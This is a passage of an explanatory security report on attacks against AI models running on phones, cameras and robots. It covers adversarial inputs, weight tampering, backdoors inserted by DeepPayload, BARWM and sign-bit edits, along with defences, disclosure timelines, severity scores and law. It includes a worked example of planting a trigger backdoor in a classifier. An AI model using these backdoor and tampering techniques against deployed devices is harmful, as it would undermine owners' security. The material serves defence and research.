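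Running a model on different hardware doesn't seem to protect it much from these attacks. Shah and colleagues attacked a model for recognising handwritten digits on a powerful computer, then ran the same model on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. At a strength of ε = 0.31, the attack changed 67.9% of the answers on both. For a gesture-recognition model, the figure was 95.76% at ε = 0.9 on both a computer and an ESP32 microcontroller.

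The researchers call this transferability, a term that usually refers to attacks working on a different model, but here only the hardware and file format changed. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.31 is almost a third of the way from black to white, though the researchers describe the changes as imperceptible. At 0.01, the attack changed only 2.5% of the digit model's answers. The experiment shows that small devices are as vulnerable as large ones, but it does not show that subtle changes would fool them.

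An attack can also work on a model that the attacker hasn't copied. In *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021), Huang, Hu and Chen designed attacks using public models similar to those in Android apps. The attacks succeeded against all ten apps they tested. Huang and Chen followed this with *Smart App Attack* (2022), the study mentioned earlier in which attacks succeeded against 38 of 53 apps. Huang and colleagues' survey also describes researchers who attacked AI models in iPhone apps by studying the Android versions of the same apps.

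All 53 apps used models fine-tuned from public ones, so these results should concern any manufacturer that does the same. They don't show how well an attack would transfer to a detector trained from scratch. A count of apps also doesn't show what share of altered pictures would fool each one.

To fool a camera, an attacker has to print or wear something, because they can't set the value of each pixel. A change in distance or angle can spoil the effect, as the Wyze researchers found with their pictures of a car and a dog. A stolen model therefore puts a fleet of message filters at much greater risk than a fleet of security cameras. Even with a copied detector, a burglar would still have to test any pattern outdoors.

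A manufacturer could try to limit the damage by giving each device a different model. Oesch and colleagues suggest varying the random starting point of training, the fine-tuning data or the network's structure. Attacks can still carry over between such models, so researchers have trained groups of models to have different weaknesses. But they designed those methods for models that work together on one device, and nobody knows whether the methods protect a fleet in which each device runs only one of the models.

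Oesch and colleagues propose a test in which researchers would copy the models from one or more devices, design attacks on them, and measure how often the attacks work on other devices. The researchers should report results for different numbers of copied models, because an attacker who has ten models can look for an input that fools all ten, and such an input is more likely to fool an eleventh. Retraining succeeded in the preliminary phone-app test, which gives some reason for hope, but that test used only one simple network.

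Until someone runs the larger test, periodically replacing the model on every device may be more practical than maintaining many versions. Guyomard and colleagues acknowledge that their altered pictures may not work on a newer version of SafetyCore. The attacker could copy the new model and start again, but would have to do so after every update.

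## What happens when an attacker alters the model itself?

Model tampering means changing the weights, structure or settings of a deployed model. The model can then give wrong answers even when its inputs are genuine. A burglar with root access to a home camera could change its detector to miss people, and wouldn't need to feed it footage of an empty porch or carry a printed pattern to fool it.

The crudest method is to replace the whole model. The substitute needs the same format and input and output shapes, or the program that runs it will probably crash. An attacker can also keep the original file and change some of the numbers in it, called weights. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever a trigger, such as a particular symbol, appears in the input. Otherwise the model behaves normally. Attackers can add a backdoor by editing weights,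 retraining the model or attaching extra layers. Some models also change legitimately after delivery, through downloads or training on the device, and an attacker may be able to misuse those features.

### A small edit with a large effect

Suppose the last layer of a model receives two features that are never negative, which is common because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The layer multiplies the features by each class's weights, adds the results and picks the class with the higher score. For the features (1, 2), the scores are:

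| Class | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |
| B | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| A, after the attacker reverses its signs | (−0.5, −0.4) | −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3 |

For the input (1, 2), the model picks class A before the edit and class B after it. The edit also changes the result for other inputs. The original model picks A whenever the second feature is more than half the first. After the edit, A's score is below zero and B's is above zero for every input of this kind except (0, 0), where they tie, so the model can no longer output "A".

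A standard 32-bit number stores its sign in a single bit, so an attacker who flips the signs of two weights changes two bits. The edit has a large effect because these weights feed directly into the answer.

It is also easy to notice. If A means "person", the owner will soon wonder why the camera never reports anyone. A more careful attacker could add a backdoor by changing one number. They would look for a third feature that is almost always zero but rises when a certain symbol is in view. Suppose both classes have a weight of 0 for this feature, and the attacker changes B's weight to 10. For an ordinary picture with the features (1, 2, 0), the scores are still 1.3 and 1.0. If the symbol raises the third feature to 0.5, B's score becomes 1.0 + 5 = 6.0 and the model outputs B.

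In a real network, the hard part is finding such a feature, or a combination of weights with the same effect. Qi (2022), in *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, noted that existing attacks relied heavily on gradients to choose which weights to overwrite, and considered this a drawback for a real attacker. That reliance is less of an obstacle now that researchers have tools for recovering gradients from phone models.

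### Sixteen bytes in an Apple model

Agyemang and colleagues edited the weights of two models built into Apple's iOS 26.1. One model chooses between grouping a user's events and showing the most recent. The researchers overwrote four of its weights (16 bytes) with extreme values. On seven of eight test inputs, the model's answer changed from grouping to showing the most recent, with a reported probability of 1. On the eighth, the result became a 50/50 tie.

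The attack changed 16 bytes of a 208-byte weight file, or one thirteenth of it, so the result doesn't show that 16 bytes would be enough to take over a large image model.

The other model predicts whether a user will engage with a widget, a small panel on the phone's home screen. The researchers reversed the signs of 64 bytes of weights in its final layer, much as in the example above. The model's prediction for every test input changed from "Not Engaged" to "Engaged".

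The researchers ran both tests on a jailbroken virtual iPhone. They loaded the altered files from their normal location and read the predictions at the model interface, but did not observe a running system feature acting on those predictions. If one did, a user would probably just see worse suggestions. More importantly, nothing stopped the altered files from loading, and the researchers found no checksum or signature check on the weights in the code they inspected. They used hashes themselves to confirm that they had restored the original files.

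The only protection they observed was the sealed system volume, which holds both models. Their jailbreak let them make this volume writable until the next restart, which restored the seal and the original predictions.

An attacker with only runtime root on an ordinary iPhone couldn't unseal the volume, so this attack would fail. The attacker could still access Apple's downloaded models, but Agyemang and colleagues don't report tampering with any of them.

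An attacker who controls the boot chain could suspend the seal, as the researchers did, and perhaps also make the altered models survive a restart, which the researchers didn't demonstrate.

Because Apple reuses model files across its products, an edit developed on one copy should have the same effect on the others, but the attacker would still need write access to each device.

### DeepPayload: a backdoor attached to the model

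Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, added a backdoor without changing any of the model's existing weights. Their tool turns a model file into a graph of operations and adds a second path from the input to the output. On this path, a small network called a trigger detector looks for an object the attacker has chosen. A few arithmetic operations then select the answer:

final answer = m × attacker's answer + (1 − m) × original answer

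Here, m is 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Ordinary software would use an "if" statement, but the formula needs only operations that model formats already support. The tool saves the result as a new model that can replace the old one in the app.

The attacker needs about five photographs of the trigger. The researchers pasted these into ordinary pictures at different sizes, angles and brightness levels to train the detector. Then they tested it on photographs taken by 30 people. It found 89.3% of the warning icons displayed on a phone screen, 73.2% of the face masks and 58.1% of the handwritten letter Ts. The 93.5% success rate for triggering the backdoor in the paper's summary is actually the detector's overall accuracy for the warning icon, including pictures without a trigger.

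Attaching the backdoor to five standard image models added less than 2 milliseconds to each inference and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

The researchers next tried 116 Android apps. They unpacked each app, replaced its model and repackaged it. With the altered model, 54 of the apps still ran normally, including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. The researchers don't report testing the trigger in all 54, but they show it in three, including an app that reads banknotes aloud for blind people. That app read a 20-euro note with a handwritten mark on it as 500 Hungarian forints.

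Of the 62 failures, 34 were in apps that detected repackaging, for example by checking the developer's signature. Most of the others happened because the tool didn't support the model's format or type of input. The attack also failed on the smart home camera apps in the collection.

This attack used repackaged apps, so a victim would have to install the altered version. Nobody's live device was attacked. An attacker with root could avoid repackaging here too, by changing the model in an already installed app.

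### BARWM: retraining the model with invisible triggers

Anyone who inspects the structure of a model altered by DeepPayload can see the extra path. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called BARWM that avoids this by retraining the model, which changes its weights but not its structure. The attacker first rebuilds a trainable copy with the same layers and weights. They then collect new training pictures, because the originals aren't available, and use a separate network to hide a secret string in some of them as a faint pattern. The attacker labels those pictures with the wrong answer they want, retrains the copy and converts it back to the phone format.

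The researchers collected 38,387 apps, extracted 89 models and attacked the 11 image classifiers whose purpose and labels they understood. On average, the backdoor worked on 96.38% of pictures containing the trigger, compared with 83.88% for DeepPayload. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 91.22% to 91.15%.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to DeepPayload. Wei and colleagues tested it with a handwritten T, the trigger its inventors had found hardest to detect. They also found that DeepPayload cut the accuracy of two large standard models by about 35 percentage points, while the original study had measured a drop of 0.9 points on both. The new trigger detector may have reacted to ordinary pictures, perhaps because these two models expect pixel values on a different scale. That seems likelier than Wei and colleagues' suggestion that large networks are more sensitive to the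 added path, since the path runs beside the original layers and shouldn't disturb them.

Two older retraining methods, one using a white square as the trigger and the other using random noise, also succeeded more than 95% of the time on the app models. Retraining therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, and the invisible trigger mainly helps with concealment.

The trigger would also be awkward to use with a live camera, because BARWM calculates a different pattern for each picture and the attacker needs the picture first. This works for a photograph uploaded to an app. A burglar can't easily add a faint pattern to a camera's view of a porch, and one who could alter the frames wouldn't need a backdoor. Wei and colleagues imagine a camera that mistakes a rifle for a mobile phone, but they tested models from real apps on a server, using altered image files. They didn't report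 attacking a live device.

### TYPHON: choosing weights without retraining

TYPHON (2026) changes selected weights without retraining the model. According to Huang and colleagues, it first builds a writable copy of the model, because phone frameworks normally let an app run a model but not edit it. It then calculates malicious values for the selected weights. The changes can make the model less accurate or add a backdoor, while the model still gives useful answers to ordinary inputs.

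In their survey, Huang and colleagues, two of whom worked on TYPHON, call it the first practical attack of its kind on phone models. They don't give a success rate or say whether the researchers repackaged an app or attacked a live device. They acknowledge that finding the right weights is still difficult in a large network, where changing one weight can affect many answers.

THEMIS, a related tool, gives some idea of how widely this kind of rewriting works. It edits the weights of finished phone models to add a watermark, a secret response that lets a company recognise a stolen copy. The watermark is technically close to a backdoor, except that the owner adds it. The survey reports that THEMIS succeeded on 327 of 403 apps. Some failures were due to protection against repackaging, which an attacker with root might be able to avoid.

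### Models that are supposed to change

Apple's Core ML lets developers mark a model as updatable, so that the phone can retrain it on the user's data. Agyemang and colleagues found 11 copies of three Apple models marked this way. They had tampered with two of the three models, and the third predicts network bandwidth.

Each updatable model comes with a separate folder describing which layers the phone may retrain. The researchers corrupted those folders, but the predictions stayed the same because the phone runs the model from the ordinary weight file. They also found that the update process never wrote to the copies Apple had shipped. They therefore did not show that an attacker could tamper with a model through the update feature.

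Tampering is harder to recognise when the phone can retrain the model, because a change to the weight file could be the result of normal personalisation. In a model that should never change, any difference from the original is suspicious. An attacker might also give the training process false examples instead of editing the file, so that the phone's own software writes the bad weights. Huang and colleagues describe the security of on-device training as unexplored, so it's hard to say how practical this attack would be.

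Replacing a model as it downloads is better understood. Li and colleagues point out that if an app fetches its model while running, an attacker who can intercept the traffic could substitute a different model. If the app keeps its model in storage that other apps can write to, a malicious app could replace the model without root access. Their study didn't test either attack.

### Why edit weights when root can change the output?

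An attacker with root can usually get the same wrong answer more easily without altering the model. On the Wyze camera, changing a threshold in a settings file was enough to suppress alerts. The attacker could also change the message that the inference program sends after it detects someone. Neither change requires finding the right weights or collecting training pictures, so a burglar who needs the camera to miss only one visit has little reason to edit the weights.

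A backdoor's advantage is that it is selective. A camera that never reports anyone may arouse suspicion the first time the owner comes home and gets no alert. A backdoored detector would continue to report the family, the neighbours and the postman, and ignore only someone carrying the trigger. But an attacker with root could get the same result without putting this rule inside the model. DeepPayload's trigger detector has just 30,625 parameters, and the attacker could run it as a separate program that changes the model's output whenever it detects the trigger.

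Putting the rule in the model may hide it better. A person reading a settings file would notice a threshold of 0.99, but could not tell by looking at a weight of −0.4 that it used to be 0.4. Li and colleagues submitted their altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and none raised an alert. The researchers had expected this because they hadn't changed any code, which is what most antivirus programs look at. Hua, Wang and colleagues went further in *MalModel* and hid malicious payloads in the parameters of phone models.

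This kind of stealth works only against someone who doesn't have the original file. Comparing the hashes of the two files would reveal a single changed bit as easily as a new program.

The best reason to alter the weights is probably that the change can last. On a device that keeps its model outside the signed volume, a changed model might survive a restart, while a changed system program won't. The model could keep giving wrong answers after the manufacturer has fixed the flaw that gave the attacker root, until an update replaces it. Changed settings, such as a threshold, could last just as long if the device stores them in the same place, so altering the weights has this advantage only over changing the code.

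An attacker has more reason to alter the model when they do not have root on the victim's device. Someone who distributes a repackaged app or intercepts a model download can supply an altered model but cannot control the output afterward. The malicious rule therefore has to be in the files the victim receives, and the model is a good place to hide it.

### Checking the model before it runs

The basic defence is for the manufacturer to sign each model file. The device can then check the signature when it loads the model, as secure boot does for firmware. If an attacker has changed even one weight, the check fails and the device can refuse to run the model.

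Agyemang and colleagues say that a hash check at load time would have caught all their edits with little overhead. This is true if the attacker changes only the weights. But someone who can suspend the seal on the system volume might also be able to disable the program that does the checking, so the check has to run somewhere the attacker can't change.

MMGuard, a tool described by Huang and colleagues, adds a hash check to Android apps and ties each model to its app, so that the model gives poor answers outside it. The tool could protect 37 of 43 apps automatically. It added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up, part of which was spent unpacking the weights. However, the check runs inside the app, where an attacker can reverse engineer it or interfere with it.

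Even a sound signature check covers only some kinds of tampering.

| What the attacker does | Does a signature check at load time catch it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Edits or replaces the stored model | Yes | Sealed storage, which prevents a lasting change |
| Restores an older signed model with a known weakness | No | Rollback prevention that covers the model's version |
| Changes the weights in RAM after the check | No | Running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) |
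| Disables the check | No | Doing the check in a TEE |
| Gets a backdoored model into an official release | No | Testing before release and monitoring afterwards |

Rollback prevention is easy to overlook for models. A camera may refuse to install old firmware but still accept last year's detection model, because the model carries the manufacturer's genuine signature. If a burglar knows a pattern that fooled last year's model, restoring that version is easier than designing a backdoor.

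Attestation lets the manufacturer's server detect that a device is running the wrong model, if the device measures the model as well as the operating system. The server could then reject the device's results or send it a fresh copy of the model. But a measurement taken when the model loads doesn't reveal later changes in memory. Oesch and colleagues also caution that attestation and monitoring can't cover inputs that nobody has tested, which is a serious limit when a backdoor responds only to a secret trigger.

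A model that retrains itself on the device needs a different check, because the manufacturer can't sign weights that don't exist yet. Oesch and colleagues discuss a similar problem with devices that rearrange their weights to hide them from power measurements, and suggest checking the approved original model and the code that transforms it. A phone could apply the same idea to personalisation by accepting new weights only from its approved training program. That would stop an attacker from writing the weights file directly, but not from feeding the program false examples.

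If a backdoored model carries a valid signature, checking the signature won't expose the backdoor, so defenders have to examine the model. Li and colleagues suggest scanning models for unusual structures, which could catch DeepPayload but not BARWM. They also note that most detection methods in 2021 required retraining the model or testing it on many samples, which is difficult on a finished device. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that becomes active only after the full-precision model is quantized. A developer who tests the model only before shrinking it this way for a phone would miss the backdoor and then sign the quantized model.

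### Why encryption isn't enough

Wei and colleagues recommend defending against their attack, BARWM, by encrypting the model and its labels, masking the weights, converting the model to native code and restricting access to authorised users. These measures are mainly meant to prevent theft, but they could help because the attacker has to read the model before retraining it. An attacker who gets past them can still install the altered version if nothing checks it.

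Oesch and colleagues treat confidentiality and integrity as independent goals, and encryption alone provides only confidentiality. Some common types of encryption combine each bit of the file with a bit of a secret stream, so flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted one. An attacker who knew where class A's weights were stored could therefore reverse their signs without the key and without learning their values. Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a code that reveals any change. It still fails if an attacker with root access can get the key, because they can then encrypt an altered model and produce a valid code for it.

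A model can also be protected from tampering without being secret. Anyone can read many of the models in Apple's public firmware, but an attacker with only runtime root can't alter the copies on the sealed volume. If a camera manufacturer's detector is a lightly modified public model, signing the file may be more useful than encrypting it. A copy of the model may be worth little, but the camera's owner still needs the camera to run the right one.

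## How are these flaws disclosed and fixed?

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. The Wi-Fi-name flaw in the Wyze V4 camera went through these steps quickly and in order.

HiddenLayer reported the flaw on 3 June 2024 through the process on Wyze's security page, and Wyze acknowledged the report the same day. Wyze confirmed the flaw on 7 June and released fixed firmware on 11 July. HiddenLayer published the details of the attack on 19 July, which gave owners eight days to install the update first.

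The flaw also got a CVE, a public identifier that lets vendors, researchers and scanning tools refer to the same vulnerability. MITRE runs the CVE programme with US government funding, but several hundred other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, assign most of the identifiers. The programme authorises each one to cover an agreed area. Many are vendors that number flaws in their own products, and others are security companies, research groups and government agencies.

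HiddenLayer is one of these authorities and assigned CVE-2024-37066 to its own discovery. According to MITRE's *CVE-2024-37066* (2024), it reserved the number on 31 May, three days before it contacted Wyze. A CVE number therefore doesn't prove that the vendor has confirmed a flaw, or even heard of it. Some numbers also appear late. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6247* (2024), the record for the same type of flaw in the Wyze V3, dates from 22 November 2024, ten months after Wyze fixed the flaw.

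### How long the fixes took

| Case | Reported to the vendor | Details published | Latest known patch status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyze V3, two contest flaws | 9 November 2023 | 21 June 2024 | Fixed 18 January 2024 |
| Wyze V4 | 3 June 2024 | 19 July 2024 | Fixed 11 July 2024 |
| Unitree, UniPwn | 14 May 2025 | 20 September 2025 | Still unfixed on 7 October 2025 |
| TP-Link Tapo C200, 2025 | 22 July 2025 | 19 December 2025 | Vendor advisory on 20 December 2025 |
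| Shark vacuums | March 2026 | 13 July 2026 | Fixed on the server 20 July 2026 |
| TP-Link Tapo C200, 2026 | 16 April 2026 | Vendor advisory in August, researchers' account by mid-September | Two flaws fixed 18 August 2026. A more serious one was still under private disclosure in mid-September. |
| Unitree, UniBLEed | About May 2026 | 27 August 2026 | Server flaw fixed in July or early August. No confirmed firmware fix by 28 August. |

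The Wyze V3 flaws were reported through the 2023 Pwn2Own contest, whose organiser passes successful attacks on to the vendors. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Wyze Cam v3 Realtek Wi-Fi Driver Heap-Based Buffer Overflow* (2024) describes a flaw that let a nearby attacker run code in the kernel. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Wyze Cam v3 Wi-Fi SSID OS Command Injection* (2024) covers the Wi-Fi-name flaw, which required the attacker to be physically present.

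Wyze fixed both flaws ten weeks after the report, and the organiser waited another five months to publish. *Security-advisory*, a post on Wyze's customer forum, lists each flaw's type and the firmware that fixed it, and is much more informative than the company's release notes. The list shows that Wyze fixed the Wi-Fi-name flaw in seven products within a week in January 2024. It then released the V4 in March with the same flaw.

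evilsocket's *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025) describes flaws that let an attacker without a password crash a home camera or move it to another Wi-Fi network. The camera costs less than €20. The researcher followed a "90+30" rule, which usually gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix and customers another 30 to install it. TP-Link promised a fix by the end of November, then postponed it and missed the new date. evilsocket published after 150 days, and TP-Link issued its advisory the next day.

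The following April, the security company OPSWAT reported new flaws in the same model. One let an attacker on the local network open an administrator's session without the password. According to OPSWAT's *Authentication Bypass and DoS Vulnerabilities*, TP-Link took 85 days to confirm the findings and another 39 to release the fix.

TP-Link may have been working on the flaws before it confirmed them. TP-Link's *Security Advisory* (2026) lists the fixed firmware as build 260709 for the C200 and build 260521 for a related camera, the C120. If these numbers are dates, TP-Link built the C120 firmware in May and the C200 firmware on 9 July, the day before it confirmed the flaws to OPSWAT. Researchers can't tell from outside whether a vendor that doesn't reply is working on a fix.

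OPSWAT also found a flaw that could give an attacker full control of the C200, and in mid-September it was still withholding the details until a fix was available. *Zero-Day Flaw in TP-Link Cameras Enables Covert Eavesdropping* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Dahvid Schloss of the security firm Suzu Labs, who guesses that this flaw gives root access. Schloss considers the password bypass less dangerous than it sounds, because someone already inside a home network is unlikely to be targeting the baby monitor. That is probably true for most homes, but evilsocket counted about 25,000 C200s directly exposed to the internet.

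SharkNinja, which makes Shark vacuums, acknowledged tokay0's report in March 2026. CyberInsider reports that the flaw was still open when tokay0 published on 13 July, after the usual 90-day disclosure period. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that the company fixed it on 20 July and said it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability". That statement doesn't mention the weak debug protections that had let tokay0 extract the certificate. Someone who buys a Shark vacuum may still be able to extract its certificate, but that certificate should no longer work on other people's vacuums.

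Unitree's replies varied the most. According to GCVE's record of UniPwn, the company indicated in July 2025, two months after the first contact, that a fix might take years. The researchers published in September, and updates released by early October had not fixed the flaw. By 2026, an attacker needed a different key for each G1 robot, which suggests that Unitree had replaced the shared keys on that model but doesn't show whether it fixed its other robots.

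In January 2026, AHA!, a Texas hacker group that can assign CVEs, published another Unitree flaw without telling the company. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) cites "past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications" as the reason.

Laflamme had a much better experience a few months later. Paganini reports that Unitree fixed its server about two months after Laflamme's report and paid him $5,000, and that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. The remaining flaws were in the robot's firmware, and The Hacker News could not verify that any released version fixed them. Still, Unitree's response is a good reason to notify a vendor even if it handled the last report badly, since sending an email takes the researcher very little effort.

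### What a severity score measures

Most CVE records include a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the system. The base score runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage they can do. It doesn't measure how many devices have the flaw or how likely anyone is to attack them.

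In version 3.1, the formula for a flaw whose direct effects stay within one system is:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the damage is high. An attacker with root on a camera can normally read its data, change it and stop the camera working, so all three are 0.56 and the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87.

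AV is the attack vector, or where the attacker has to be. The other three values depend on how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether anyone besides the attacker has to act. For CVE-2024-37066, the scorers chose the option easiest for the attacker in all three cases, which gives 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, and disagreed only about the attack vector.

| Where the attacker has to be | AV | Exploitability | Base score | Rating |
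|---|---|---|---|---|
| In physical contact with the camera | 0.20 | 0.91 | 6.8 | Medium |
| Nearby, for example in Bluetooth range | 0.62 | 2.84 | 8.8 | High |
| Anywhere on the internet (for comparison) | 0.85 | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |

GCVE's *CVE-2024-37066* (2024) lists two severity scores for the flaw. HiddenLayer, which discovered it, scored it 6.8 ("Medium") on the basis that an attacker needs physical contact with the device. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 8.8 on the basis that an attacker only needs to be nearby. In the security company Tenable's database, *CVE-2024-37066* (2024) shows the 8.8 score and a "High" rating, but not HiddenLayer's "Medium" rating.

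Both choices are defensible. HiddenLayer's advisory says the attacker has to be within Bluetooth range, which supports the higher score. But the flawed code runs during set-up, and an attacker would probably have to handle a working camera to start set-up on it. An attacker could also wait nearby until the owner sets up a new camera. Because that requires another person's action, it would lower UI to 0.62 and give a score of 8.0.

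UniPwn's estimated score of 7.3 in the GCVE record is partly based on a more doubtful assumption, that the attacker has to be a logged-in user. A second flaw lets anyone bypass the login, and the record describes the login requirement as somewhat misleading. Without that requirement, the score would be 8.1. Another assumption is that an attack doesn't affect availability, although an attacker with root can shut the robot down. Changing both assumptions would raise the score to 8.8.

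Other measures estimate whether anyone will use a flaw. For the Wyze V4 flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation in July 2024 and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. In November 2026, the statistical model EPSS estimated the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days at about 1.8%. For an owner, these assessments and the firmware version matter more than the difference between scores of 6.8 and 8.8.

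### Records that name the wrong camera

The records also differ on which camera has the flaw. HiddenLayer's advisory lists the Wyze Cam V4, with firmware up to and including 4.52.4.9887. The description in NVD's *CVE-2024-37066 Detail* (2024) lists the V4 Pro, with firmware before 4.50.4.9222. MITRE's official record has the same description, but its list of affected versions has the same firmware limit as HiddenLayer's advisory. NVD's machine-readable data, which scanning tools use, lists the V4.

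The affected camera is almost certainly the V4, because Wyze lists an 11 July fix for a command-injection flaw in that model. In the same list, version numbers beginning with 4.50 belong to another camera, the Pan v3, so the description may contain a number from the wrong product. A V4 owner with version 4.52.4.9887 who read only the description could conclude that it was about a different model and an older version, even though their camera had the flaw.

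Vendors that assign their own CVEs have a conflict of interest. evilsocket points out that TP-Link became a CVE numbering authority while advertising that it had fewer CVEs than its competitors. Of the four bugs numbered in evilsocket's write-up, three have CVEs. The fourth, which let anyone list the Wi-Fi networks near a camera and so work out the camera's location, has none.

That is a reason for suspicion, but TP-Link has also described one of its own flaws as more serious than first reported. evilsocket had reported it as a way to crash the camera, without closely checking whether it could do more. TP-Link's *Security Advisory on Vulnerabilities in Tapo C100* now describes it as remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run their own programs on the camera. HiddenLayer had the opposite incentive, since a security company benefits from alarming discoveries, but it gave the Wyze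 flaw it found a lower score than the government did.

### Is a readable or editable model a vulnerability?

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Vendors often apply a narrower test and ask whether the attacker crosses a security boundary, that is, does something the system's rules should have prevented.

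Apple applied this test to three reports from Agyemang and colleagues. One concerned a hand-gesture model that crashes any app that loads it, because Apple's software reads past the end of the weight file. The other two concerned internal build labels and an internal storage address that Apple had left in its model files. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports. It replied that the bug "only crashes your own application process" and so doesn't cross a security boundary.

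The researchers agree. The crash would have been more serious if a stranger could trigger it by sending a video. A background service on the phone uses the same model to analyse media, so they tested it with a video that had hands in it, and the service didn't crash. The build labels could help someone identify unreleased models, but they don't give access to anything, and the researchers got nothing from the storage address when they tested it.

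None of the three reports covered reading or editing weights, so Apple's refusals don't settle whether either is a vulnerability. Agyemang and colleagues never filed a report about the missing run-time check on weights, which only an attacker with root could exploit. They also didn't file one about the message filters' poor results on phishing texts, which they considered a question of how well the classifier works.

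The boundary test works well for most models. Apple distributes many of its models in readable form, so reading one crosses no boundary. If an attacker with root could read weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), that would be a vulnerability, because the TEE exists to prevent it. Root can normally overwrite files on unprotected storage, but an ordinary app that could overwrite another app's model would cross a boundary. On the Wyze V4, the Wi-Fi-name flaw is clearly a vulnerability, and HiddenLayer's advisory covers it without mentioning the detector.

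Without a report, the people who could add a missing protection may never learn that it is missing. There is also no deadline or public record, and nobody outside Apple knows whether the company has considered checking weights when a model loads. Agyemang and colleagues could have suggested this check to Apple without calling its absence a vulnerability.

### What the law requires of manufacturers

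The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market.

A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The manufacturer sends these reports to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and also has to inform affected users. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, except that the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

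Under the act, a flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it on a system without the system owner's permission. Neither tokay0's attack on his own second vacuum nor Laflamme's attack on two robots in a room would have met this test. SharkNinja would therefore have had no duty under Article 14 to tell the authorities, even if it had received the same report after September 2026.

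From December 2027, manufacturers will have much broader duties. They will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, fix new ones without delay and have a coordinated disclosure policy. They will also have to provide security updates for at least five years in most cases, and publish a description of each flaw once a fix is available. Launching a camera with a flaw already fixed in seven of the company's other products, as Wyze did with the V4, would probably break the rule on known vulnerabilities. A release note that read only "Bug fixes" wouldn't meet the requirement to describe each flaw.

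The UK's rules are older and require less. They were set by the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and regulations made in 2023, and have applied since 29 April 2024. Manufacturers of consumer connected products may not use universal default passwords. They must publish a contact for reporting flaws, say when the reporter can expect an acknowledgement and progress updates, and state how long the product will receive security updates. The rules set no deadline for a fix and no minimum period for updates. The password rule doesn't cover cryptographic keys, so keys like the ones Unitree built into every robot wouldn't break it.

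Neither regime gives AI models specific protection in ordinary consumer products. But from December 2027, the EU act will require manufacturers to protect data, programs and settings against changes that the user hasn't authorised, in proportion to the risk. That wording seems broad enough to cover a detector's weights and alert thresholds. It protects a camera's owner from a burglar who edits the model, but it doesn't protect the manufacturer from an owner who edits it. The UK's three requirements don't address model integrity.

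The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples and tampering with models only in its requirements for high-risk systems, which probably don't include a person detector in a home camera.

### What protects the researchers

Researchers have less legal certainty than manufacturers. Laws against hacking usually depend on whether someone had permission to access a computer, so taking apart a purchased camera is legally safer than testing the company's servers, even when the worst flaw is on the server. tokay0 ran commands only on his own vacuums but also monitored messages from other people's, and a prosecutor could treat those two activities very differently.

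The UK Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990 without a defence for good-faith security research, and ministers said in December 2025 that they planned to create one. In the EU, the NIS2 directive encourages member states not to prosecute such researchers but leaves the decision to each state. Belgium has given conditional protection since 2023 to people who promptly report what they find. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to have a disclosure policy but gives researchers no immunity.

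Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the main federal hacking law. A later administration can withdraw this policy, and it doesn't stop companies from suing. US copyright rules also include a renewable exemption that lets researchers bypass digital locks to test the security of devices they have lawfully acquired. In 2024, officials declined to add an exemption for testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. Someone who breaks a model's encryption to look for security flaws may therefore have clearer protection than someone who does it to test the model for bias.

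### Publishing when there is no fix

When a vendor gives no useful response to a report, the researcher has to choose between leaving owners uninformed and publishing the flaw, which also informs attackers. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) argues that when a vendor doesn't act, publication can warn people and point out ways to reduce the risk.

Publication may also pressure the vendor. SharkNinja had the report for about four months and fixed the flaw a week after tokay0 published. TP-Link issued its advisory a day after evilsocket's post. But TP-Link had already scheduled its fix for that month, so the timing could be partly coincidence, and UniPwn was still unfixed two and a half weeks after it was made public.

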